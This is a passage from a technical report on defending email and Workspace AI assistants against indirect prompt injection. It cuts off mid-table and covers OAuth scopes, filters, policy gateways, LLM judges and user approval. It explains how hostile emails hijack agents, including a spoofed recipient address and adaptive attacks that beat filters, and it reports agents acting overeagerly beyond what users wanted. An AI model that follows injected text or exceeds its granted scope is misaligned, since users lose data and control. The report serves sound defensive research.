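| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

For Opus 4.7, rounding alone could explain the gap, because a true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1%, and the formula then gives 5.4%. But rounding can't explain the difference between 99.2% and 63% for Opus 4.5.

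This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 1.6% of the time in one scenario out of 16, and never in the other 15. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has about an 80% chance of at least one success in the weak scenario and no chance in the rest, so the overall rate is 5.0%.

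An attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, which pushes the true figure above the formula's. In these tests, the differences between scenarios, which push it the other way, seem to have mattered more. A more skilful or patient attacker could make adaptation matter more, so the formula isn't a safe upper limit.

### Many mailboxes

An attacker can also target many people once each. Suppose 100,000 people use assistants built on the same model, and each assistant reads one hostile email. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker can expect 100 successes. If the assistants had permissions as broad as those in the earlier example, each of those 100 people could lose a whole mailbox.

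This average is the same whether or not the outcomes are independent, but the spread around it changes. If the outcomes were independent, nearly every mailing of this size would succeed against between 70 and 130 people. At the other extreme, if each wording worked on either everyone or no one, 999 mailings out of 1,000 would fail completely and one would succeed against all 100,000 people.

The second possibility favours an attacker who prepares, because anyone can open an account with the same assistant, test different wordings and send out only one that works. The 0.1% figure for an untested attempt would then understate the danger.

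A wording that works on one account may fail on another. In some AgentDojo experiments with GPT-4o, the standard attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it addressed the user and the model in general terms. Using the wrong name for the user lowered the success rate to 23.2%, while using the right names for both user and model raised it only to 47.7%. An attacker who writes to thousands of people would therefore do better to leave names out.

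Repeated exposure over time also raises the chance that an attack succeeds. If one person's assistant reads a new hostile email every day for a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 31%. Few people are likely to receive that many. An attack success rate measures how often attacks work once hostile text reaches the model, so predicting how many users will be harmed also requires an estimate of how often such text arrives.

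### Google's tests with and without a defence

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google tests its defences on the Workspace products themselves. Google collects attacks from its own human testers, software that generates and refines attacks, outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. Another program then writes many variants of the catalogued attacks. Google trains its defences on some variants and holds back others for evaluation.

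Google simulates attacks on several Workspace apps, including Gmail and Docs, using a standard set of test material. It runs the set with and without a particular defence, keeping everything else the same, so the difference in results measures what that defence adds. AgentDojo can't measure this for Gmail because its simulated mailbox doesn't include Google's defences.

The method shares a weakness with fixed attack sets. It tests a new defence on variants of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that the defence misses. Google's human testers and attack software may find such attacks, but the comparison includes them only after staff have catalogued them.

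Gavish gives no attack success rate, with or without a defence, and doesn't say how many attacks the tests include or how the results differ between Gmail and Docs. The post's only percentage is a 75% increase in the production of synthetic attack data. Google says that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions has lowered attacks' success rate without making the model less efficient at ordinary work. Without the figures, a customer can't tell whether the rate fell from 50% to 40% or from 1% to 0.1%.

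## How far do narrow permissions and separate agent identities help?

Even the most resistant models follow some injected instructions, so the damage also depends on what the agent's credentials allow. A Gmail assistant uses OAuth tokens, and Google's servers reject any request outside a token's scopes, whatever text the model has read. But scopes are coarse, so a token that allows a useful task usually allows harmful ones too.

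### What a Google scope can express

A scope specifies a kind of data and the operations allowed on it. The table lists the main scopes for mail, files and events, as Google describes them to developers.

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Reading all messages and settings |
| `gmail.metadata` | Reading labels and headers, such as sender and subject, but not the body |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail, with no access to the mailbox |
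| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, changing and sending mail, but not deleting it immediately and permanently |
| `drive` | Seeing, editing, creating, deleting and sharing all files |
| `drive.readonly` | Seeing and downloading all files |
| `drive.file` | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting only files that the user opens or creates with the app |
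| `calendar.events` | Seeing and editing events on all the user's calendars |
| `calendar.events.owned` | Seeing, creating, changing and deleting events on calendars the user owns |
| `calendar.freebusy` | Seeing when the user is available |
| `calendar.app.created` | Making secondary calendars and managing the events on them |

Each Gmail scope limits which operations an assistant can perform but applies to every message in the mailbox, so no scope can restrict the assistant to today's mail or to mail from colleagues. An assistant with only `gmail.metadata` would never read instructions hidden in a message body, but it would also miss most meeting proposals, and an attacker could still put instructions in the subject line.

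Gmail has no scope for drafting without sending, because `gmail.compose` covers both. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, a guide for developers whose apps are under review, recommends `gmail.send` to those who don't need to manage drafts. Switching to `gmail.send` removes access to the user's drafts but keeps the ability to send, which an attacker needs to get data out.

Google Drive has a scope for individual files, `drive.file`. An app with this scope can open the Google Picker, a window in which the user browses Drive and selects what to share. An injected instruction can't make the app use this scope to open a file the user never chose.

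Two calendar scopes would suit the meeting task well. Google describes `calendar.app.created` as permission to make secondary calendars and manage their events, and `calendar.freebusy` as permission to view the user's availability. With only these two scopes, an assistant could avoid clashes and put Ariel's budget review in a separate calendar it had created, but it couldn't read the descriptions of the user's other appointments. Gemini copied such details in the attack Miggo demonstrated. Google's Calendar connector uses the broader `calendar.events` scope for changes.

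### Three everyday tasks

The next table shows what an injected instruction could do with a token that has only the scopes a task needs. The harness or Google's approval requests might still stop some of these calls.

| Task | Scopes needed | What an injected instruction could do | A limit that no scope expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's mail | `gmail.readonly` | Read any message, however old, and put its text in the answer; falsify the summary | Only today's messages |
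| Schedule a meeting proposed by email | `gmail.readonly`, `calendar.events.owned` | Read any message; change or delete existing events; invite an outsider to an event that contains private mail | One new event, with no guests from outside the company |
| File an attachment in Drive | `gmail.readonly`, `drive.file` | Read any message; copy mail into a new file and share it; delete files the user has opened with the app | This attachment, in this folder, with no sharing |

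In the summary task, the token gives the attacker no way to move mail out of the account, so the attacker would need another route, such as a link or an image in the assistant's answer. Each of the other tasks adds a scope that provides a route, although neither scope is for sending mail. For calendar events, Google emails an invitation to each guest. For files, Google says `drive.file` works with every type of resource in the Drive API, so it presumably includes the sharing settings of the files it covers.

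If the user also wants the assistant to email the summary to the team, it needs `gmail.send`. That scope can't be limited to colleagues, so the same token would also let the assistant email the attacker.

### Removing a tool without removing the permission

In July 2026, Google's Gmail connector could save drafts but not send them. However, its setup instructions include the `gmail.compose` scope, so the token also allows sending. A script that obtained the token could presumably bypass the connector and send mail through the Gmail API.

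*Hardened Google Workspace MCP*, the security documentation for a modified open-source connector, shows how easily developers can miss this. The connector has no tools for sending mail, sharing files or creating mail filters, which could forward incoming messages. Its calendar tool can't add guests. According to the documentation, the connector can't send mail because it doesn't request `gmail.send`. But the connector requests `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify`, and according to Google, both allow sending. It also requests the full `drive` and `calendar` scopes, which include sharing. Of the three actions the connector has no tools for, the token's scopes block only creating mail filters.

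According to the documentation, the hardest risk to reduce is that Claude could write code that calls Google's APIs with the same credentials. The remaining tools can also leak data. An outsider who can open a folder can immediately see any new document created there, and the connector has no information about who has access to each folder.

A developer can close the gap by dropping unneeded scopes, where narrower ones exist, or by keeping the token in a vault that generated code can't reach. Anthropic considered narrow scopes for Managed Agents but relied on a vault instead. It argued that narrow scoping assumes Claude can't do much with a limited token, an assumption that may fail as models improve. Narrow scopes still help alongside a vault because they limit the calls the proxy makes with the token.

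Agent frameworks are the software kits that developers use to build harnesses. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but don't check by default whether each call is authorised.

### Workspace Studio's separate clients

Google Workspace Studio lets office workers build automated "flows" without writing code, such as one that reads incoming invoices and notifies the accounts team. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes how Google limits these flows.

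Studio gives a flow its own OAuth client ID, the identifier under which software requests access from Google. That ID gets only the scopes that the flow's steps need, so the flow doesn't run with all of its owner's rights. Google publishes the scopes for each type of step. Limiting scopes this way works better for a flow than for a general assistant because the flow's owner chooses the steps in advance.

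In Quinney's example, a flow that sends email through Gmail can't access Drive or Chat. If an injection takes over the flow, the attacker can reach only the owner's mailbox and the relevant Gmail actions. That still exposes a lot if the flow both reads and sends mail, because the attacker could search years of messages, open attachments, collect password-reset links and write to colleagues in the owner's name. Some attachments are probably copies of Drive files. A message may also contain a link that lets anyone open a Drive file, which the attacker could use even if the flow has no Drive permission. A flow that only sends a weekly reminder is much safer, since the `gmail.send` permission doesn't let it read anything.

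Studio therefore also uses a series of classifiers to detect injections. One of them compares the prompt, the retrieved content and the output to check whether outside text has changed what the flow is doing. If it detects a change, Studio stops the flow. Quinney gives no detection rate, and adaptive attackers have beaten most published filters.

Administrators can also require the owner's approval before a flow sends sensitive data outside the company. This comes close to the rule "send only to colleagues", which OAuth can't express. But it doesn't stop an injected message from reaching a colleague, whose own assistant may then read it. The protection also depends on how well owners judge the requests.

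Two kinds of data-loss prevention (DLP) rules add limits based on content. Gemini DLP rules stop Gemini from accessing chosen Drive files, such as those labeled "Financial", even if the flow has a Drive scope. Quinney describes these rules only for Drive, so they may not protect a copy of a restricted file attached to an email. Studio DLP rules can block a step or require the owner to confirm it, depending on what data the flow has used and who could see the step's result.

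If something goes wrong, an administrator can pause every flow or withdraw a single scope, such as Drive access, from one flow. According to Google's help page for administrators, a pause also stops runs already in progress, but the dashboard shows only new flows created by approved testers. Many companies may therefore not be able to use it for their existing flows yet.

### Acting as the user or under a separate identity

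Google's Workspace connectors act as the user, and Google says they inherit the user's permissions. Within its scopes, an assistant using them can therefore open any document the user can, including those shared by other people. Its edits may also look like the user's own.

An agent can instead have its own identity, such as a service account (an account for software). A new service account has no access to anyone's documents, so people share files with it as they would with a new colleague. An administrator can disable the account without locking anyone out. Microsoft (2026) recommends managed identities with narrowly defined roles, because agents carry out long sequences of actions across several systems without a person approving each step.

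A separate identity suits shared documents better than personal mail, because an assistant that summarises someone's inbox needs access to that inbox whichever identity it uses. An agent that serves several people can also become a confused deputy. Suppose the finance team shares the payroll file with a company-wide agent. A request from an employee in another department, or an instruction hidden in an email, could lead the agent to reveal the file, because the agent has permission to read it. If the agent acted with that employee's authority, Drive would refuse access.

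A separate account can have more power than any single user. Glean's *Set up Google Workspace service credential* describes a service account that can impersonate Workspace users to read their mail and files, which Google calls domain-wide delegation. If an administrator authorises it for the whole company, one hijacked agent could read everyone's mail. Google also reserves one of its most sensitive scopes, which covers mail-forwarding rules, for service accounts of this kind.

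Studio combines the two approaches by giving each flow its own client ID and part of its owner's authority. Administrators decide whether colleagues see the flow's name or the owner's next to an action. According to Quinney, the audit logs record both either way, and the entries for Gmail and Drive include the flow's unique identifier. This helps with a problem Anthropic noticed, which is that an injected action appears in a log only as an authorised request. An investigator can at least identify the flow and its owner, though not necessarily the email that influenced it. When Google (2026) announced these features on 17 August, the extra log details and the choice of name applied only to newly created flows.

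Google has also begun to treat agents differently from other software. Developers who use its Workspace connectors must register an OAuth client marked for use by an AI-powered agent, according to Google's security instructions. In the admin console, companies can trust an agent with all Workspace services, limit it to chosen scopes or block it from Google data entirely, according to another Google help page.

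### Permissions that expire

A token limited to one session is useless after the session ends, so there is less reason to steal it. An agent can still misuse a permission during the session, even after the task no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "privilege creep" and proposes a way to measure it.

Their main measure is the number of unnecessary permissions an agent has at each step, summed over the task. For example, a task might have three steps that each need one permission: reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at each step, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires at the end of its step, the total is 0.

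Across 12 invented workflows, the averages were 26, 13 and 0. Yu and colleagues also ran a small test with Qwen2 7B, an older open-weight model, and a simulated mail account. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the conversation. After it sent the approved reply, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. That message went out in all nine attack runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three runs with expiring ones. The model completed the user's task in every run.

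This is one workflow with one small model, and the permission each step needed was known in advance. That often isn't possible with a real assistant, which decides what to do next after reading the mail. The injection also arrived after the permission to send had expired. Instructions in the original email could have changed the recipient of the legitimate reply while that permission was still valid.

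### Keeping an agent inside one organisation

Companies that use Google Cloud can also restrict whose resources an agent may access. Principal Access Boundaries limit a chosen group of identities to a chosen set of resources, such as those the company owns. If an attacker created a storage folder and gave the company's agent permission to write to it, the boundary would still prevent the agent from putting data there.

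A boundary can apply to an agent's own identity or to a user whose authority the agent uses. A boundary on the user also restricts the user's own work, which is another reason to give the agent a separate identity. The boundary doesn't cover uploads made with the attacker's own token, so a company would still need the organisation header to block those.

Google Cloud also suggests that organisations worried about exfiltration through its services use VPC Service Controls, which put a perimeter around their cloud resources. These controls don't limit whom an agent can email.

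### Letting software choose the permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. In *MiniScope* (2025), Zhu, Tseng and colleagues designed a system that calculates the permissions instead.

MiniScope sits between the agent and the services it uses. It first reads each service's public documentation to find out which API methods each scope allows. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

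minimise Σ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

Here *x*ₛ is 1 if the set includes scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*s*) is normally the number of methods the scope allows. The solver is useful because several scopes often cover the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods.

If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or always, or to deny them. It then gives the agent a session token. For each call, MiniScope checks the permissions linked to this token and attaches the user's real credentials only if those permissions cover the call.

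Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with an email about a campus film night. The user asks the assistant to reply, but the email also contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. Deletion requires a broader scope than replying, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail, and the user can see that something is wrong. If the email had contained an instruction to include private information in the reply, the permission to send would have covered it, and MiniScope wouldn't have asked for anything unusual. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't protect against attacks within a granted scope.

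Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Calendar and Drive. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes, commercial models matched the answer from MiniScope's solver 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. They also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 API methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete mail, although its interface offered only reading. Claude's Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files that its read-only tools didn't need. These results date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

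The solver's definition of "least" can favor the Google Calendar scope that exposes more calendars. `calendar.events.readonly` covers events on all the user's calendars, while `calendar.events.owned.readonly` covers only calendars the user owns. But MiniScope ranks the second scope as broader because it allows more API methods, so the solver would choose the first for a task that either scope would cover.

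Another difficulty is that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) compared the methods that different scopes allow across 517 Google APIs and that permissions allow in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365. Xu generated tasks from the structure of these APIs. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and 30% to 33% of the Microsoft ones, at least two minimal sets of permissions were sufficient, and each allowed something the other didn't.

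For example, a program can read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two scopes. The first allows 286 methods, 144 of which can change something, while the second allows 565, of which only 61 can. Which is safer depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or about damage. MiniScope normally chooses the scope with fewer methods, so it would choose the first, even though that scope allows more kinds of changes.

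Xu also asked six leading models to choose the smallest permission from lists that included needlessly broad ones. They did far better than the agents in the earlier test, which had to choose tools while working on a task, and picked a minimal permission in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permission.

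Another approach is to let users decide who may receive each piece of data. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that might ask the user whether the assistant may email a particular file to a particular person. It remembers the answer for later requests. Scopes can't express this kind of limit. GAAP blocked every attempt to steal data in the paper's tests, but it isn't designed to prevent other harm, such as deleted mail.

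### Broken tasks and extra consent screens

Narrow permissions sometimes block work the user wants done. For example, an assistant with read-only calendar scopes can't add the budget review. Google warns that a flow may not work as expected after an administrator restricts its scopes. GAAP reduced agents' task completion rate by up to 10%.

Changing an existing app's permissions is also disruptive. Google tells developers who move to narrower scopes to revoke the old tokens and ask users for consent again. If a developer revokes a token while its user is away, the app's background requests fail until the user returns. With the Picker, the user also has to select each existing file. In desktop and mobile apps, Google doesn't allow a Picker request for `drive.file` to include any other scope, so an assistant that files attachments would need separate consent for Gmail.

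*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of these architectures should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden by simulating three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. One simulated user, a language model told to be careful about security, had to confirm about a quarter as often with MiniScope as with a system that asked about each API method separately. All the users were simulated, so the test can't show how many people would tire of the questions.

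People who tire of permission questions can choose "Always allow". In the simulation, a user who always chose it got no more questions once the agent had every permission it needed for the three months of requests. Instructions injected through an email could then make the agent use any of those permissions without asking the user.

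## Can a check on each call tell an injected request from a wanted one?

A check on each call can be narrower than a standing permission, because it can take account of the particular recipient, file or amount.

Suppose a user types "Send the report to Anna" to an assistant that can search and send mail. The assistant searches the mailbox for Anna's address. One result is an email from an attacker posing as Anna, which says she has a new address. The model puts that address into the call that sends the report. The assistant has made the two calls the user wanted, a search and an email, but the email has the wrong recipient.

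Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) call this within-tool hijacking in *ToolFence*, meaning that the attacker changes a sensitive argument but not the choice of tool. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests related "task-tampering" attacks in a benchmark of 90 cases. In Anna's case, the email doesn't even have to contain an instruction.

Four kinds of check might catch the mistake. A filter can scan the email, fixed rules can restrict the call, a second model can compare the call with what the user asked for, and the user can approve or refuse the call.

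### Filters on what the agent reads

A content filter scans text for signs of an injection, ideally before the model reads it. Google Cloud sells one called Model Armor. Poehnelt's *Protect Gmail AI Agents with Model Armor* shows how it fits into a Gmail connector. The connector's read tool fetches a message's text from Gmail and sends it to Model Armor. If Model Armor reports an injection or a malicious link, the model gets an error message instead of the email.

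The administrator chooses how confident Model Armor must be before it flags something. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the highest threshold flags only near-certain cases, while the lowest flags text at the slightest indication and so blocks much more text that is harmless. Google Cloud suggests a medium threshold for injections, but a high one for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for companies, to avoid false alarms.

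The administrator also decides what happens after a detection. In "inspect only" mode, Model Armor logs the detection and lets the text through. In "inspect and block" mode, it returns a verdict, and the software that called it has to stop the text. Google Cloud recommends starting with "inspect only" to see how much the filter would block.

A command-line tool for Workspace has a similar pair of modes, according to its documentation, hosted on Mintlify. The default mode, warn, attaches a note about the detection to the email and passes on the full text. Block mode withholds the text. If the request to Model Armor fails, the tool logs a warning and carries on. If a developer turns on scanning but keeps the default, the agent therefore still receives the hostile email, along with a record of the attack.

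Google requires developers who use its Workspace MCP servers to screen prompts and responses, either with Model Armor or with their own filter. Developers who use their own filter must document it so that users can accept the risk. Google's policy for Workspace developers also requires protection against prompt injection, alongside security measures such as encryption. Neither rule limits how many attacks a filter may miss.

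A developer can apply Model Armor to every call to Google's MCP servers within a project by creating a "floor setting", a minimum set of filters. The example command in Google's guide turns on blocking and the filters for malicious links and dangerous content. It does not include an option for the injection filter, so a developer who copies it presumably has to add that filter separately. Google also warns that Model Armor records everything it scans when logging is enabled, so a mail assistant's logs would contain private messages.

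In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an adaptive, automated search for injections beat Model Armor more than 90% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model behind it. Two other filters did as badly, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter that sees them out of context can't flag them without also flagging a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, because filters are easy to install.

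False alarms matter a lot because hostile emails are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter blocks 90% of injections and 1% of harmless mail. For every 10,000 emails, it will block about 100 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 hostile ones. More than 99% of the mail it blocks is harmless, so the user has a good reason to turn it off. These rates are invented, but *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of injection detectors on web pages, found that even strong detectors reject many harmless pages.

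*Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran the injections against real models to test whether a filter catches the attacks most likely to work. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 44% of the attacks that the filter Prompt-Guard-2 had missed succeeded, compared with 37% of those it had flagged, a difference within the margin of error. The filter missed 60% of the attacks that worked.

One result in *BrowseSafe++* supports a separate scanning step. In about 74% of cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had recognised that injection in a separate detection test. A model may therefore follow text during a task that it would flag if it were only scanning. The filter also has to scan the same version of the text that the agent reads. Converting pages to Markdown, a simple text format, lowered detection by 14 to 16 percentage points, even though the full injection remained.

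The email about Anna's address would probably get past any of these filters, because people who really change addresses send emails with much the same wording.

### Fixed rules at a gateway

A policy gateway is a component outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call according to rules. For a mail assistant, an administrator might write rules like these:

```
tool: send_message
  to:           one address, in the company's domain
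                or the user's contacts
  attachments:  at most one file
  limit:        ten messages an hour
  sequence:     not after opening mail from an unknown sender
  otherwise:    hold for the user's approval
```

Ordinary code can apply all of these rules, so no wording in an email can change the result. The rule on recipients would hold the report if the false address given for Anna was outside the company and not in the user's contacts. It would also hold a report that the user wanted to send to a new client.

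The sequence rule disrupts ordinary work more. It is meant to keep an assistant from acting on a stranger's instructions just after reading them. But most inboxes contain mail from strangers, and an assistant has to read mail before it can answer it. If the assistant read the morning's messages, the gateway would hold everything it tried to send afterwards. Administrators can add exceptions, but each one gives an attacker another sequence to use.

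Google has a central policy engine for Gemini in Workspace. According to Gavish, it controls which actions need the user's confirmation, which links Gemini must not display, and which tools may follow one another. Google's staff can change these policies through configuration files, so when a new attack is discovered, they can block a text pattern much faster than they could retrain a model. Gavish doesn't publish the rules, so outsiders can't judge how often they interfere with ordinary tasks.

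Companies can buy a similar component. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a gateway that permits or denies access to each tool by name or by whether the tool is read-only. By default, the gateway blocks tools that the company hasn't registered. These rules don't help with Anna's report, because the assistant uses a tool that the company has permitted.

How well a check works depends on how the developer writes its rule. Saboo and Dong built a refund agent whose gateway, in their published code, is meant to stop a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. It blocks any order update that doesn't contain the text "149.00". This works for a demonstration with a single order, but in a real shop it would block correct refunds for every other price, and it would allow a $10,000 refund if "149.00" appeared anywhere else in the update. A sound rule would look up the order's price and compare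 it with the refund amount.

The gateway also searches prompts for a list of suspicious phrases. Saboo and Dong's example attack differs slightly from every phrase on the list, so the published code would let the prompt through, but the amount rule would then block the refund. The phrase list fails because an attacker can say the same thing in many ways, whereas a refund of $10,000 has to contain that amount.

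Checks in ordinary code also did better in larger tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when a program checked the model's answers before the user received them. The task suited such a program because the developers had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. Protecting a mailbox this way is harder because its owner can't list in advance every sentence that should stay private.

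*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares a warning in the prompt with a monitor outside the model. With a very small Qwen model and the warning, the estimated chance of a successful attack rose from 45% after one attempt to 99.5% after ten. With one version of the monitor, it was 7.7% after ten attempts, and 23.1% if the attacker controlled the model completely.

### Judges that compare the call with the request

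Fixed rules don't depend on what the user asked for, so Google Cloud also offers a policy engine that uses a language model as a judge. The engine grew out of Contextual Agent Security, a design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that checks each tool call the agent's model proposes. The gateway passes the call to an engine, along with the user's prompt, the conversation so far and any rules the company has written in plain English. The engine decides whether the call fits the user's intent and obeys the rules. If the call fails either test, the gateway removes it and gives the agent the reason.

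The judge has an easy decision if the user asked for a summary of the calendar and the model proposes to send an email. Google Cloud's main example is harder. Jordan asks an assistant to read new mail each morning and "process what you can". A message from Sasha contains an instruction to forward all of Jordan's incoming mail to an outside address. The engine should block this, but Jordan's request is so open that it could reasonably include forwarding some messages. The judge is also a language model, so Sasha's text may influence it too if the conversation it receives includes that text. The overview gives no error rates.

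ToolFence, a system by Li and colleagues, uses a model less often and doesn't show the model any outside text while it is setting the rules. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, then lists which calls the task should need and how many times each may run. For every sensitive argument, it also records where the value may come from, which can be the user's own words or the output of a particular tool.

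Ordinary code then checks each call. In simplified form, a call *c* runs only if

right stage ∧ permitted tool and effect ∧ permitted source for each sensitive argument ∧ uses left > 0.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay. The list allows one payment of that amount to that name. If hostile text leads the model to propose paying $100 to Mallory instead, the code blocks the call because the recipient doesn't match, even though the tool and amount do. It would also block a second payment to BillPay. When the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model reviews the proposal and can add the call.

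Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with 11 other defences on four benchmarks. The table gives some of their results with the model Qwen3-max. The attacks in AgentLAB are longer than those in AgentDojo and build up over many steps.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentLAB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| A language model that removes suspicious text | 63.2% | 0.8% | 60.3% |
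| Tool Filter, which selects the tools for a task in advance | 48.3% | 1.5% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL, which plans before reading outside text | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| AttriGuard, which retests each call with less outside influence | 61.2% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

ToolFence took 1.6 times as long as an unprotected agent on a sample of AgentDojo tasks, while CaMeL took 13 times as long. ToolFence is weakest on AgentLAB, where an attacker who spreads hints over several records can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

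In another test, with Llama 3.3 70B and a mix of attacks, Li and colleagues measured what each part of ToolFence contributes. Without a defence, 45.4% of attacks succeeded. A model that judged every call reduced this to 7.0%, and ToolFence reduced it to 5.1% while using a judge about a third as often. Removing ToolFence's checks on arguments raised the rate to 24.0%, so much of the protection comes from checking where an argument came from, which a list of permitted tools can't do.

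Li and colleagues also collected 285 calls that the user hadn't authorised. Approval by tool name alone would have let through 89% of them, while the full set of conditions let through five. Most of the improvement came from blocking repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage, two types of violation that the researchers had added to the test themselves. All five failures came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the account number had a permitted source. The researchers regard this as a limit of the method, because a record of where a value came from can't show that someone deceived the user.

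SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, separates what prompts a call from what authorises it. After each tool result, a model that can't see the rest of the conversation checks whether the text, on its own, urges an action, but doesn't have to decide whether the text is malicious. If the text urges an action, SARA records the proposed action and its details, and from then on reviews every call that would have an outside effect.

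A call passes the review if it stays within what the user asked for, builds on earlier steps that actually ran, and has support for each of its arguments in the request or an authorised step. Repetition doesn't count as support, because otherwise an attacker could get an address accepted by having the agent come across it twice.

The researchers tested SARA on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. Together, the two benchmarks had more than 8,700 attack cases for each model.

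| Model and benchmark | Attack success without SARA | With SARA | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% | 5.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% | 9.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% | 6.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% | 11.8 points |

CaMeL had a slightly lower attack success rate in three of the four settings, but it reduced task completion by 16 to 40 percentage points. ClawGuard, which derives rules from the user's goal and enforces them before each call, still let through 4% to 7% of attacks. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. Without SARA's veto over arguments, attack success rose to between 2.5% and 2.7%, which again suggests that the arguments are the part of the call to check.

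Neither study tested attacks adapted to the defence. The SARA tests used four standard wordings, and the ToolFence tests mostly used six. A program generated and refined the AgentLAB attacks, but it had finished before ToolFence was involved. Published defences with similar scores have failed against adaptive attacks. The fixed part of ToolFence should hold up better, since its code doesn't interpret the attacker's prose. But that prose could still persuade the models that review missing calls in ToolFence or judge calls in SARA.

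### Approval by the user

A person can know things that no filter or judge can, such as Anna's real address. Google's policy for Workspace developers mentions asking users to confirm each use of a tool as a way to get consent in context. The main risk of such confirmations, named in Google Cloud's *AI security and safety*, is that overly trusting users will approve harmful actions without checking them.

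Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. An attentive user would have approved even more if nearly all the requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users paid less attention as the requests piled up, an effect called approval fatigue. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with supervising them.

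The sandbox for shell commands cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic later added an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks many of the remaining actions. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude does more than the user wanted.

The 17% is a miss rate for overeager actions, which don't need an attacker, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses prompt injection. It still shows that a classifier that rarely interrupts people will also let some unwanted actions through. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

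Approval fails in a different way when the attacker deceives the user first. In Anthropic's phishing test, the prompt that the employee gave Claude Code included instructions to steal the employee's cloud credentials, so a judge that compares calls with the user's request would have found a match. ToolFence would have had the same difficulty as with the false landlord. If asked clearly whether to send credentials to an outside address, the employee might have refused, but they had already trusted the colleague enough to run the prompt. A fixed rule against sending credential files anywhere would still have worked.

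### Two emails with the same words

The next table applies each check to the report for Anna. The results follow from how the checks work and are not measurements.

| Check | What it examines | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
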